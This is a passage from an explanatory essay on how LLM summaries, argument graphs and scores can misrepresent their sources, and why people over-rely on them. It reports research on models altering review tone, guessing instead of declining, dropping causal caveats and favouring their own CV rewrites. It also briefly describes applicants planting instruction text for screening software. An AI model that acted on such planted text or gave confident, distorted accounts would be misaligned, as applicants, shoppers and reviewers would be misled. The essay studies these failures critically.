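C has no attackers, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. B has one attacker of strength 1, so it gets 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A has one attacker of strength 0.5, so it gets 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The argument for closing the street is again stronger than the objection to it.

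The next table shows what happens if the system misses a link, or if a fourth resident replies that the trial street has its own car park (D), which attacks C.

| Graph | A: close the street | B: shops lose trade | C: trade held steady | Grounded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links found | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | {A, C} |
| Link from C to B missed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | {B, C} |
| Link from B to A missed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | {A, C} |
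| D attacks C | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | {B, D} |

If the system misses the link from C to B, nothing defeats the objection about trade. The grounded set becomes {B, C}, A falls to 0.5, and the recommendation changes from closing the street to leaving it open. The system has still found all three arguments, so a list of the points raised would look complete. If the system instead misses the link from B to A, the recommendation stays the same, but the case for closure looks unopposed.

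The two rules can also disagree about the same graph. When D attacks C, grounded semantics rejects A, while the graded rule only lowers A's score from 0.67 to 0.6. A system that recommends closure whenever A scores above 0.5 would still recommend it, but one that recommends whichever of A and B is stronger would not. A single link affects the graded scores less sharply, but these scores are not probabilities, and someone has to decide how to turn them into a recommendation.

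If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, grounded semantics accepts neither. The graded rule gives each a strength of about 0.62, the positive solution of x = 1 / (1 + x). Neither result gives the council a recommendation, which is reasonable if the replies don't settle the question.

Both rules depend on correct merging. Suppose fifty people write that the shops will lose trade, and the system treats these as fifty separate arguments. C now has to attack all of them. Even if the system finds 95% of such links, it has only about an 8% chance of finding all fifty, and missing one is enough for grounded semantics to reject A. Under the graded rule, A falls to 1 / (1 + 50 × 0.5), or 0.04, even if the system misses nothing. If the system instead merges too much, and combines "the shops will lose trade" with "disabled customers won't reach the pharmacy", the trial's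 sales figures will appear to answer both.

### Counting people or weighing reasons

A system can instead count how many people make each point. In key point analysis, it matches each comment to short statements such as "the shops will lose trade". Ajjour and colleagues explain that these key points should be general enough to cover many comments but still informative. Theme counts use broader labels, such as "local business", which can group people who expect shops to suffer with people who expect them to benefit.

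Counting is easier to automate because it doesn't require the system to find links between comments. Guida (2025) tested four LLMs on over 2,000 comments about six polarising topics. Overall, the models were good at finding arguments from a list prepared in advance. They did worse on long, nuanced or emotional comments, which may well come from the people most affected.

Counting how many people raise a concern helps a council see how widely residents share it. Forty shopkeepers' reports that they lost customers during earlier roadworks are better evidence than one such report. Counting may be enough for a group decision that depends mainly on preferences, such as where a team should hold its annual meeting. But people who reply to a consultation are not a random sample of residents, and an organised campaign can send the same letter 500 times.

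Weighing arguments can reveal a decisive point that a count would hide, such as the burns that two reviewers reported in the tablet example. Wyner and colleagues argue that one critical review among a hundred may matter most if it undermines the others. Similarly, if four members of a hiring panel like an applicant but the fifth discovers that the applicant's required licence has expired, the objection still stands despite the four votes in favour.

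However, both scoring rules fully accept a claim that nobody has attacked, even if it is false. Pirozelli and colleagues note that frameworks of this kind are poorly equipped to judge whether individual premises are plausible. A system could first ask an LLM to rate the arguments, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50 when Ajjour and colleagues had it rate argument quality as low, average or high.

It can also be unclear whether one argument defeats another. In an example from Wyner and colleagues, some reviewers complain that a camera's flash produces poor colours, soft images and shadows. Others reply that buyers can use a colour setting instead, that they don't need the flash even in low light, and that a video explains how to correct the shadows. Wyner and colleagues treat the complaints as defeated, so the argument for buying the camera stands. But most of these replies only help buyers who can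 do without the flash.

The street example has a similar weakness. Closing the street could improve the air and also reduce the shops' trade, so B competes with A without showing that A is false. Which reason should win depends on how much the council values health and trade. Value-based argumentation frameworks extend Dung's approach by letting an attack fail if the decision maker ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. A council that puts health first could then accept A even without the evidence from the trial. Someone still has to choose the ranking, and counts of what residents care about can inform that choice.

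Officials can therefore use both methods. If 140 people fear a loss of trade and two mention the trial, the count shows that the concern is common and the graph shows that the trial may answer it. The council could then check whether the trial street is similar enough and, if so, publish the results.

A system that combines the methods still has to recognise restatements. Pietroń and colleagues note that automated methods often do this poorly, and that training on limited data can favour popular arguments over minority ones. They point to a hybrid method called HyEnA, in which software guides people individually through a collection of opinions and then helps them combine their results into groups of arguments.

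### Is an LLM's written reasoning a graph that users can check?

An LLM's advice often looks like an argument, with reasons, an objection, a reply to the objection and a conclusion. Someone can draw this as a graph and check whether each premise is true and supports the conclusion. Cakar and Kristensson argue that this is the right standard for AI because people can't inspect each other's brains either, and instead judge each other by arguments they can verify.

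Cakar and Kristensson built a system that does much of this automatically, and demonstrated it on a risk assessment written by a group of LLM agents. The system extracts the arguments, links them and adds facts supplied by the user. Facts can attack arguments, but arguments can't attack facts, so an argument that conflicts with a fact stands out. For the demonstration, they chose facts to contradict particular statements, and the system found the conflicts. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how many unknown errors it would catch. It can also only find conflicts with facts that the user supplies.

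Text written by LLMs may also contain few objections. The risk assessment had about twelve support links for every attack, even though the agents had instructions to disagree when their expertise gave them reason to. The first 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain had about four support links per attack. Since grounded semantics accepts anything that nobody attacks, it would accept most of a one-sided text. As with omissions from a summary, users have to think of the missing objections themselves.

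A sound argument also doesn't prove that the LLM used it to reach its answer. Cakar and Kristensson set this question aside because they want to verify arguments regardless of who or what produced them. Verifying the argument may be enough for an official deciding about the street, who can accept a good argument from any source, but not for a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination and needs to know what caused the rejection.

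As with opinion mining, designers can avoid this gap by using the LLM only for extraction and ordinary code to apply the scoring rule. The graph then determines the verdict, so if an official notices that the link from C to B is missing and adds it, A's score will rise from 0.5 to 0.67. The missing link is easy to spot among three arguments, but among a thousand the official would have to realise, with no hint from the graph, that two replies from different people should be linked.

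## How far can a summary or score depart from the texts behind it?

A summary can leave out what its sources say, as the tablet summary did with the storage complaints. It can also change their tone, add something that none of them contains, or give some authors more weight than others. Scores can have the same faults. For example, an applicant's "82% match" may count a licence that the CV never mentions.

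Several of these faults can occur together. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a review of a Samsung tablet that first praises its apps, then complains about the storage limit, connection problems and the battery, and ends with the reviewer returning the tablet. An LLM's summary mentioned the storage but presented the complaints as minor drawbacks compared with the tablet's strengths. A shopper reading it would not guess that the reviewer returned the tablet.

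### Measuring changes of tone and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often LLMs change the tone of a text when they summarise it. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

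framing-change fraction = summaries with a different label / all summaries

They also measured whether summaries give too much weight to the start of a text. Their program splits the source into three equal parts and calculates how similar the summary is to each part, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. The primacy score is the share of summaries for which

similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05

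A summary with similarities of 0.92 and 0.85 would count towards the score, while one with 0.88 and 0.85 would not.

The next table combines results for four models from the preprint *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* with results for two models that Alessa and colleagues added at a peer reviewer's request.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
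|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (added) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B (added) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Different figures for this study are in circulation because the published conference version added two models to the preprint's four. The original four changed the tone in 21.86% of cases on average, compared with 26.42% for all six. The average primacy score also rose, from 5.94% to 10.12%. The added models are newer but have much higher primacy scores, so newer models don't necessarily summarise more faithfully. All six are old by the standards of late 2026, and most are small, so the results can't show how often today's best models change the tone. They may be a better guide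 to summaries that small models produce cheaply in bulk, such as Amazon's.

Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the sources and, independently, 8% of the summaries, a perfect summariser would still appear to change the tone about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models scored about that on reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review that is hard to classify often has a summary that is hard in the same way, so labelling errors probably account for less than 15%. Such errors can't easily explain the 42% and 46% that the newer models scored on interviews.

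The preprint's breakdown for reviews doesn't clearly support ScienceBlog's report that the models tend to lean positive. The most common change for all four models was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5 made this change in 7.4% of summaries and turned negative reviews neutral in another 3.9%. Summaries of this kind mostly weaken opinions, which makes good products look worse and bad ones look better.

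The primacy score has weaknesses too. It leaves out the end of the text, and Alessa and colleagues chose the 0.05 margin as a rule of thumb. A summary may also resemble the start of a review for a good reason, such as the reviewer putting the verdict there. The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether people would do better. Alessa and colleagues reply that nobody could pay people to write summaries on this scale, so the relevant question is whether the models' errors are acceptable.

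Some changes of emphasis don't alter a summary's sentiment label. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses "framing" more broadly, to mean how news summaries shape a reader's interpretation by what they emphasise and omit. For example, one summary of an article about a strike might mention only the cancelled trains, and another only the pay cut that led to the strike. Both would probably be negative, like the article, so neither would count towards the framing-change fraction.

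Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 ways to reduce these problems, such as telling the model not to alter the sentiment, or having it summarise each third of a text separately and combine the results. Some methods helped particular models with particular tasks, but none worked for all of them. One method made the model less likely to choose negative words. According to ScienceBlog, this slightly reduced changes of tone but made the model over-weight the start of the text even more.

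### What a change of tone does to buyers

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects decisions by having 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or LLM summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

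The paper's abstract and many press reports describe people as "32% more likely" to buy. The difference between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%.

The 32-point increase in purchases can't be generalized to all AI summaries, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a press release from their university, UC San Diego. In these examples, the summaries wrongly made neutral or negative reviews positive. In the preprint's breakdown, each of the four models did this to only about 4% of reviews. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and all others had no effect, the average increase would be just over one point (0.04 × 32). The experiment still shows that a summary with the wrong tone can change a decision, at least when people choose between household products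 and have no money at stake.

### Do hotel summaries read better than the reviews?

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews. They scored both with VADER, a lexicon-based tool that rates a text's sentiment from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. It reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels and shrank towards zero as ratings approached five stars.

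If the summaries really do flatter hotels this much, they mislead travellers most about the hotels they would most want to avoid. But part of the gap may come from how VADER works. It adds up the values of the words in a text to get a total, x, and converts this to a score with the formula

score = x / √(x² + 15)

Suppose each positive word is worth 2 points. A short review with two positive words has x = 4 and scores 0.72. A summary that praises the rooms, staff, breakfast, location and pool once each has x = 10 and scores 0.93. The difference is almost as large as the one Quan and Shen found, although the summary only covers more aspects and is no more enthusiastic about any one of them.

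Averaging can have a similar effect. If nine guests write reviews that score 0.9 and a tenth writes one that scores −0.9, the average is 0.72. A summary that accurately says most guests loved the hotel but one complained about noise could still score above 0.9, because most of its words are positive. The score of a single text and the average score of many texts measure different things.

The polished wording of summaries probably widens the gap further. A guest might write that the noise was "horrendous", while the summary reads "some guests mention street noise", which has few words that a lexicon would count as negative. The difference in scores is partly a fault of the measure, since both texts report noise, and partly a real change of tone, and VADER can't separate the two. The gap is smaller for the best hotels partly because scores can't exceed 1, so if a hotel's reviews average 0.95,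 its summary can score at most 0.05 higher.

Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER and on a single platform among their limitations. Holtz (2026) discussed their work at a Federal Trade Commission conference in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*. He asked whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment, and he thought the claim that AI systems always amplify favourable language was too broad for evidence from one dataset and one summariser.

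Another way to measure the gap is to estimate the star rating a reader would expect from the summary and compare it with the real average. Zhai and Ching did this for Amazon, using GPT-4.1 in place of the reader. Their regression results imply that the typical summary reads about a quarter of a star worse than the product's actual rating. This suggests that review summaries aren't flattering everywhere, though it doesn't refute the hotel study, which looked at a different platform and a different kind of summary.

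### Invented content

Alessa and colleagues' study is also the source of a widely reported hallucination rate of 60%. The researchers gave the models descriptions of political news from after their training had ended, some true and some falsified, and asked whether the events had happened. The models had no article to consult, so the figure shows how unreliable they are about events they can't know of, not how often they add false statements to a summary. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly stated that the AI hallucinated this often when asked about the products.

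More recent tests show that many models still give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports April 2026 rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also answered the most questions correctly (57%), but it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.43 × 0.86).

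Rates for newer models aren't directly comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

These rates don't translate directly into errors in summaries either, since a model that summarises a CV has the CV to work from. Guessing matters most when the text doesn't contain what the user asked for. If a recruiter's template has a field for "driving licence" and the applicant didn't mention one, a model that tends to guess may write "yes", and the recruiter couldn't tell this entry from those taken from the CV. An "unknown" option, like the one in Liskowski and Jankowski's labels, at least gives the model a correct answer to choose.

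### How fake reviews gain extra weight

A summary can reflect the reviews accurately and still mislead shoppers if some of the reviews are fake. Amazon sellers who buy fake reviews usually refund the product's price in return for five stars. Zhai and Ching argue that these reviews gain extra weight in Amazon's summaries because the summaries favour common themes. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at length, while real customers describe their own varied experiences. In an archive of older reviews, those that Zhai and Ching classified as fake averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others. When they grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the fake ones fell into a common theme, compared with 42% of the others.

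Suppose the seller of the tablet in the earlier example adds 30 paid five-star reviews to the original 70, and all 30 praise its ease of use.

| | 70 original reviews | With 30 paid reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.0 stars | 3.6 stars |
| Ease of use | 12 of 20 mentions positive (60%) | 42 of 50 mentions positive (84%) |
| Battery | 2 of 18 mentions positive (11%) | 2 of 18 mentions positive (11%) |
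| Mentions needed at a 20% threshold | 14 | 20 |
| Aspects in the summary | Ease of use, battery | Ease of use |
| Overall score, equal weights | 36% | 84% |

The paid reviews don't mention the battery, and all 16 complaints about it are still on the page. But the threshold is a share of all reviews, so it rises from 14 to 20 mentions, and the battery's 18 mentions are no longer enough to keep it in the summary. The average rating goes up by 0.6 stars, while the overall score more than doubles. If the system required a fixed 14 mentions, the battery would stay in the summary and the score would rise only to 48%. The drawback of a fixed number is that 14 mentions mean much less among 10,000 reviews than among 70.

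Nobody outside Amazon knows for certain which reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching used proxies. One was whether Amazon sells the product itself, because earlier research found that Amazon almost never buys fake reviews. Another was the credibility grade that the website RateBud gives a product's reviews, with C or lower counting as suspicious. For the archive, they used lists of suspected sellers and reviewers from earlier studies.

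For products with suspicious grades, total mentions of the displayed keywords equaled 74% of the number of reviews, compared with 40% for other products. The summaries of suspicious products were also slightly more positive than those of products with similar ratings on the same page of search results. GPT-4.1 estimated that the summaries of suspicious products sold by other companies would lead a reader to expect a rating about 0.1 stars higher than those of comparable products. The grades may also be partly circular as evidence, because RateBud uses the text of the reviews, and repetitive reviews could both lower a product's grade and increase mentions of each keyword.

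Zhai and Ching therefore ran a falsification test, which checks whether an effect disappears where the theory predicts it should. Refunding a fake reviewer's purchase costs more for expensive products, so these should have fewer fake reviews. Among products that cost more than $100, the differences between those sold by Amazon and the rest disappeared. This makes it less likely that the differences come from something else about Amazon's own products, although a smaller sample also makes any difference harder to detect.

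Sales moved in the direction the theory predicts. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to others, while those of products sold by Amazon worsened by about 10%. The two groups' trends had not differed significantly before then. This is weaker evidence than the text analysis, because Amazon didn't assign summaries at random and other changes to the site could have helped the same sellers. Zhai and Ching also took their products from search results in September 2025, which favours products whose sales had held up or grown.

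More accurate software wouldn't solve the problem because, as Zhai and Ching point out, it would find the common themes in fake reviews even more reliably. The system needs a way to judge which reviewers to believe, and neither sentiment analysis nor keyword extraction provides one.

### Authors who write for the machine

Paid reviewers may influence a summary without knowing how the software works, but other authors write with the software in mind. Job applicants use LLMs to improve their CVs, while employers use similar models to screen those CVs. Researchers use LLMs to polish papers, and some conferences and journals are trying out LLMs in peer review.

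An applicant can write for the software without deceiving anyone, for example by changing "wages administration" to "payroll" to be easier to find. At the other extreme, an author can include text intended as an instruction to the software, which a human reader may never notice. An LLM receives both its instructions and the documents as text, so it can confuse the two. If it does, the score reflects what the author wanted rather than what the document shows about them.

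An applicant can also benefit from happening to use the same model as the employer. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several LLMs write new versions and then compare the versions. After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues measured a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of a model's own version over the human one, where 0% would mean no preference. The results were less consistent when models compared their own versions with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own versions over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models.

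Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If applicants with human-written CVs had a 10% chance, those who used the employer's model would have a 12% to 16% chance. The disadvantage of a human-written CV was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting. No recruiters took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether a person would have corrected the ranking.

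These models are also out of date, and their bias can be at least partly corrected. Xu and colleagues reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human-written CVs by 17% to 63%, either by telling them to ignore where a CV came from and consider only its substance, or by combining their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

A preference for certain wording does the most harm when applicants are otherwise hard to tell apart. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of CVs in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) chose the better applicant in 96% of pairs, and larger and newer models generally did better. However, many models did not choose reliably, especially when the two CVs were similar.

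Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of CVs with identical qualifications but different wording and signs of race or gender. The models should have chosen neither applicant, but they did not reliably do so. When a recruiter asks for a ranking of 300 applicants, the software has to place one of two equally qualified applicants higher. The recruiter then sees them in 20th and 21st place, with no indication that the order depended on something like the phrasing of a CV.

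## Why do people follow automated recommendations?

An error in a summary or score does harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose software ranks a well-qualified applicant 240th out of 300 because it misread her CV, and the recruiter never opens her file. Researchers explain this reliance on rankings in several ways, and their explanations differ on what should make it more common.

| Explanation | Why the recruiter doesn't open the file | What should make this more likely |
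|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Other work occupies him | More tasks at once |
| Trust from past accuracy | The rankings he remembers were good | A long run without visible errors |
| Anchoring | He sees the rank first, and his own view stays close to it | Seeing the advice before forming a view |
| Diffusion of responsibility | He feels that others share the blame | More people or systems involved in the decision |
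| Saving effort | Reading the CV costs him more than he expects to gain | Slower checks, rarer errors, harm that falls on others |

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays the central role in automation bias. They linked this bias to complacency, or monitoring a system less closely than one should. Complacency occurred when several tasks competed for people's attention, and practice alone did not remove it. But a shortage of attention can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task.

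There is also good evidence that people follow recommendations because they trust the system. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. This suggests that trust is not the only cause, because otherwise people with a poor system should have been about as watchful as those with none.

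People can anchor on a recommendation even when they don't trust it. For example, a match score of 40% could lower a recruiter's opinion of an applicant even if he thinks the software is mediocre. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, therefore treats anchoring and automation bias as separate effects. People can also anchor on their own first answer, which would make them too slow to accept good advice.

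The evidence on responsibility is less direct. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer doesn't reliably remove it. This doesn't show that shared blame is the reason. People can also feel responsible and still follow recommendations uncritically, as did the recruiter who moved applicants on "almost blindly".

### When checking isn't worth the reviewer's time

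The effort explanation is the easiest to work out in numbers. Engineering models of how people supervise machines, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes, assume that people look at information if its expected value justifies the cost of getting it. Let p be the share of summaries that are wrong, L the reviewer's own cost from a missed error, and c the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, it pays off for the reviewer when

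p × L > c

Suppose 5% of summaries are wrong, missing an error loses the reviewer the equivalent of 60 minutes, and checking a summary takes 10 minutes. Each check then saves an average of 3 minutes (0.05 × 60), less than it takes. Over 1,000 cases, checking every summary would take about 167 hours and save 50. A reviewer who skips every check therefore saves a net 117 hours but misses 50 errors.

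Applicants or patients bear most of the harm from those errors. If each error also does one of them harm equivalent to losing 10 hours, the total harm is equivalent to 660 minutes, and a 10-minute check prevents an average of 33 minutes of it. Checking is then clearly worthwhile overall, but it still takes the reviewer more time than it saves them. Calling the decision not to check a bias is a little misleading, because the reviewer may have judged the effect on their own time correctly.

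A more accurate system makes checking even less attractive:

| Share of summaries that are wrong | Reviewer's average saving per check | Reviewer's best choice | Errors that pass in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 minutes | Check | 0 |
| 5% | 3 minutes | Skip | 50 |
| 1% | 0.6 minutes | Skip | 10 |

In this example, cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% increases the number of errors that pass from none to 50, because the reviewer stops checking. Cutting it further to 1% reduces that number to 10. At 1%, checking every summary isn't worthwhile even if the harm to applicants counts in full, since each check would prevent only 6.6 minutes of harm on average. The zero in the first row is optimistic because it assumes that checks catch every error. If they caught only 60%, each check would save the reviewer 7.2 minutes on average, and checking wouldn't be worth the reviewer's time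 even if a fifth of the summaries were wrong.

A sensible reviewer would check only the suspicious summaries. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a warning sign, and 25 of those are wrong. Checking these 100 would catch half of all the errors, and each check would take 10 minutes but save 15 on average. This works only if wrong summaries look different from correct ones, and when the text is fluent, they often don't.

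This account fits well with the experiment in which people corrected fewer AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. However, the calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, which people mostly learn by checking. A reviewer who checks one summary in twenty will examine 50 of the 1,000 and find two or three errors on average, with about an 8% chance of finding none. Reviewers who skip checks can also come to trust the system too much, because they mistake unnoticed errors for successes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking a system's reliability and rely on their earlier judgement of it. This is a conjecture, since participants in that study had only one task. If it is right, it would be a particular problem with software whose accuracy changes after an update.

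### What text adds

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), advice from an LLM differs from older automated advice in that it comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and has the same tone on every subject. A user who knows a lot about payroll and nothing about employment law gets equally confident-sounding advice on both.

An explanation can also make people feel that they have checked a recommendation when they have not checked the facts behind it. A recruiter might read that an applicant is unsuitable because the job involves managing people and she has no management experience. The conclusion follows from the reasons, so he may feel that he has examined the advice. But if the software missed the line in her CV about leading a team of four, he could not tell from the explanation alone.

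Okumura's experiment shows that LLMs can omit an important caveat when they give practical advice. He gave four LLMs, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In each scenario, two things occurred together, but the evidence didn't establish that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of responses. When asked for practical advice about the same data, they did so in only 7% to 18%. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships raised this to between 71% and 100%.

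The models could therefore produce the warning, but usually left it out when someone asked what to do. Okumura tested only the models' responses, so the experiment can't show how many managers would have followed the advice. A manager who received it would see a clear recommendation and no sign that a different question would have produced a more cautious answer.

### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

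In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that AI calls for a new concept, cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a task, such as a calculation, but stay in charge of the reasoning. They also consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they describe as specific errors of omission and commission.

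In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Most could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat in just over half of the trials, and when they did, they followed about four in five of its wrong answers. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale).

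The assistant influenced people's answers, but the experiments don't establish that anyone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender if a participant consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected that answer and solved the puzzle. Surrender in this sense is just a commission error. It includes trials in which a participant worked through the puzzle, fell for the obvious answer and then found that the assistant agreed. This could easily happen, because people without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

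Following the assistant was also not a bad policy. It was right in about half of the trials, slightly more often than people working alone. Across its right and wrong answers, participants with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the system is better than the person.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. The effort account predicts this because participants earned less if they made errors, and the trust account predicts it because the feedback exposed the assistant's mistakes. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

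The concept of "cognitive surrender" draws attention to people who accept correct answers without thinking and wouldn't have noticed an error. But automation bias already covers these people, because its formal definition describes a way of processing information as well as the errors that result. There isn't yet good evidence that cognitive surrender is a separate process. To test whether it is, researchers could record whether people attempt a problem before asking the AI, check whether they can explain the answer afterwards, and compare the AI with a human adviser who gives the same answers.

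*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematical knowledge when they used generative AI. It argues that calculators and search engines had no such effect because students still had to do the reasoning themselves. This is a reason to distinguish delegating a calculation from delegating the whole problem. But the loss of knowledge doesn't prove that students accepted the AI's solutions without scrutiny, because even a student who reads a solution carefully misses the practice of finding it.

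### Algorithm aversion

One explanation of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's, even when evidence shows that the algorithm is more reliable. Shaw and Nave cite research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, though in other studies people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of how severe the consequences of under-reliance can be. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

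Aversion and over-reliance can have the same cause if people judge a system by the errors they notice. They would then trust it too little after a visible mistake and too much after a run of mistakes they missed. For example, a summary that gets an applicant's name wrong may reduce trust in the software more than one that leaves out her best qualification.

Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both tendencies by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%,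 including trials in which the advice was right in the total. For trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8% and 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. They counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They say they included only advice that contradicted that answer, but the public's 1,592 trials are about as many as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). If all those rounds were included, a person who identified an aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would count as rejecting correct advice. Also, only about half the recommendations were correct, so if people had really rejected correct advice in 45% of all trials,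 they would have rejected nine in ten of the correct recommendations.

Neither group switched significantly more often when advised by an AI than when advised by a human analyst. At least in this task, much of what looks like automation bias may be the ordinary influence of advice.

### Who is more susceptible?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but there are other possible reasons. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against the public's 52%, which is little better than guessing. The groups still differed after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. The public also took the survey three years earlier, in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

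Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. This is compatible with the cadets' result, because a group can make errors less often without being immune. Expertise should help most where it makes checking faster. In the earlier example, an expert who needs 2 minutes instead of 10 would gain from checking, since the average saving is 3 minutes.

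Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following the assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People with more trust were more likely to follow it in both of the first two experiments. Participants who scored higher on an intelligence test followed less wrong advice in the first experiment, but intelligence had no significant effect on following in the second. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence on inexperience, overconfidence and mental workload as inconclusive. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some of the studies it cites and reduced it in others. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% of the time without one.

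Bengio and colleagues include accountability among the factors that affect automation bias. Under the effort account, one reason is that reviewers who are held accountable lose more when they miss an error. But that loss may need to grow a lot before checking is worthwhile. If 5% of summaries are wrong and each check takes 10 minutes, a reviewer would have to lose more than 200 minutes per missed error, instead of 60, for checking to save time on average.

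## How can influence be measured and told apart from agreement?

A recruiter who agrees with a system's recommendations 80% of the time may be deferring to it, or may judge applicants the same way it does. An organisation's records usually look identical in both cases because they contain the recommendation and the final decision, but not what the recruiter would have decided alone. Measuring influence requires observing or estimating that unaided decision.

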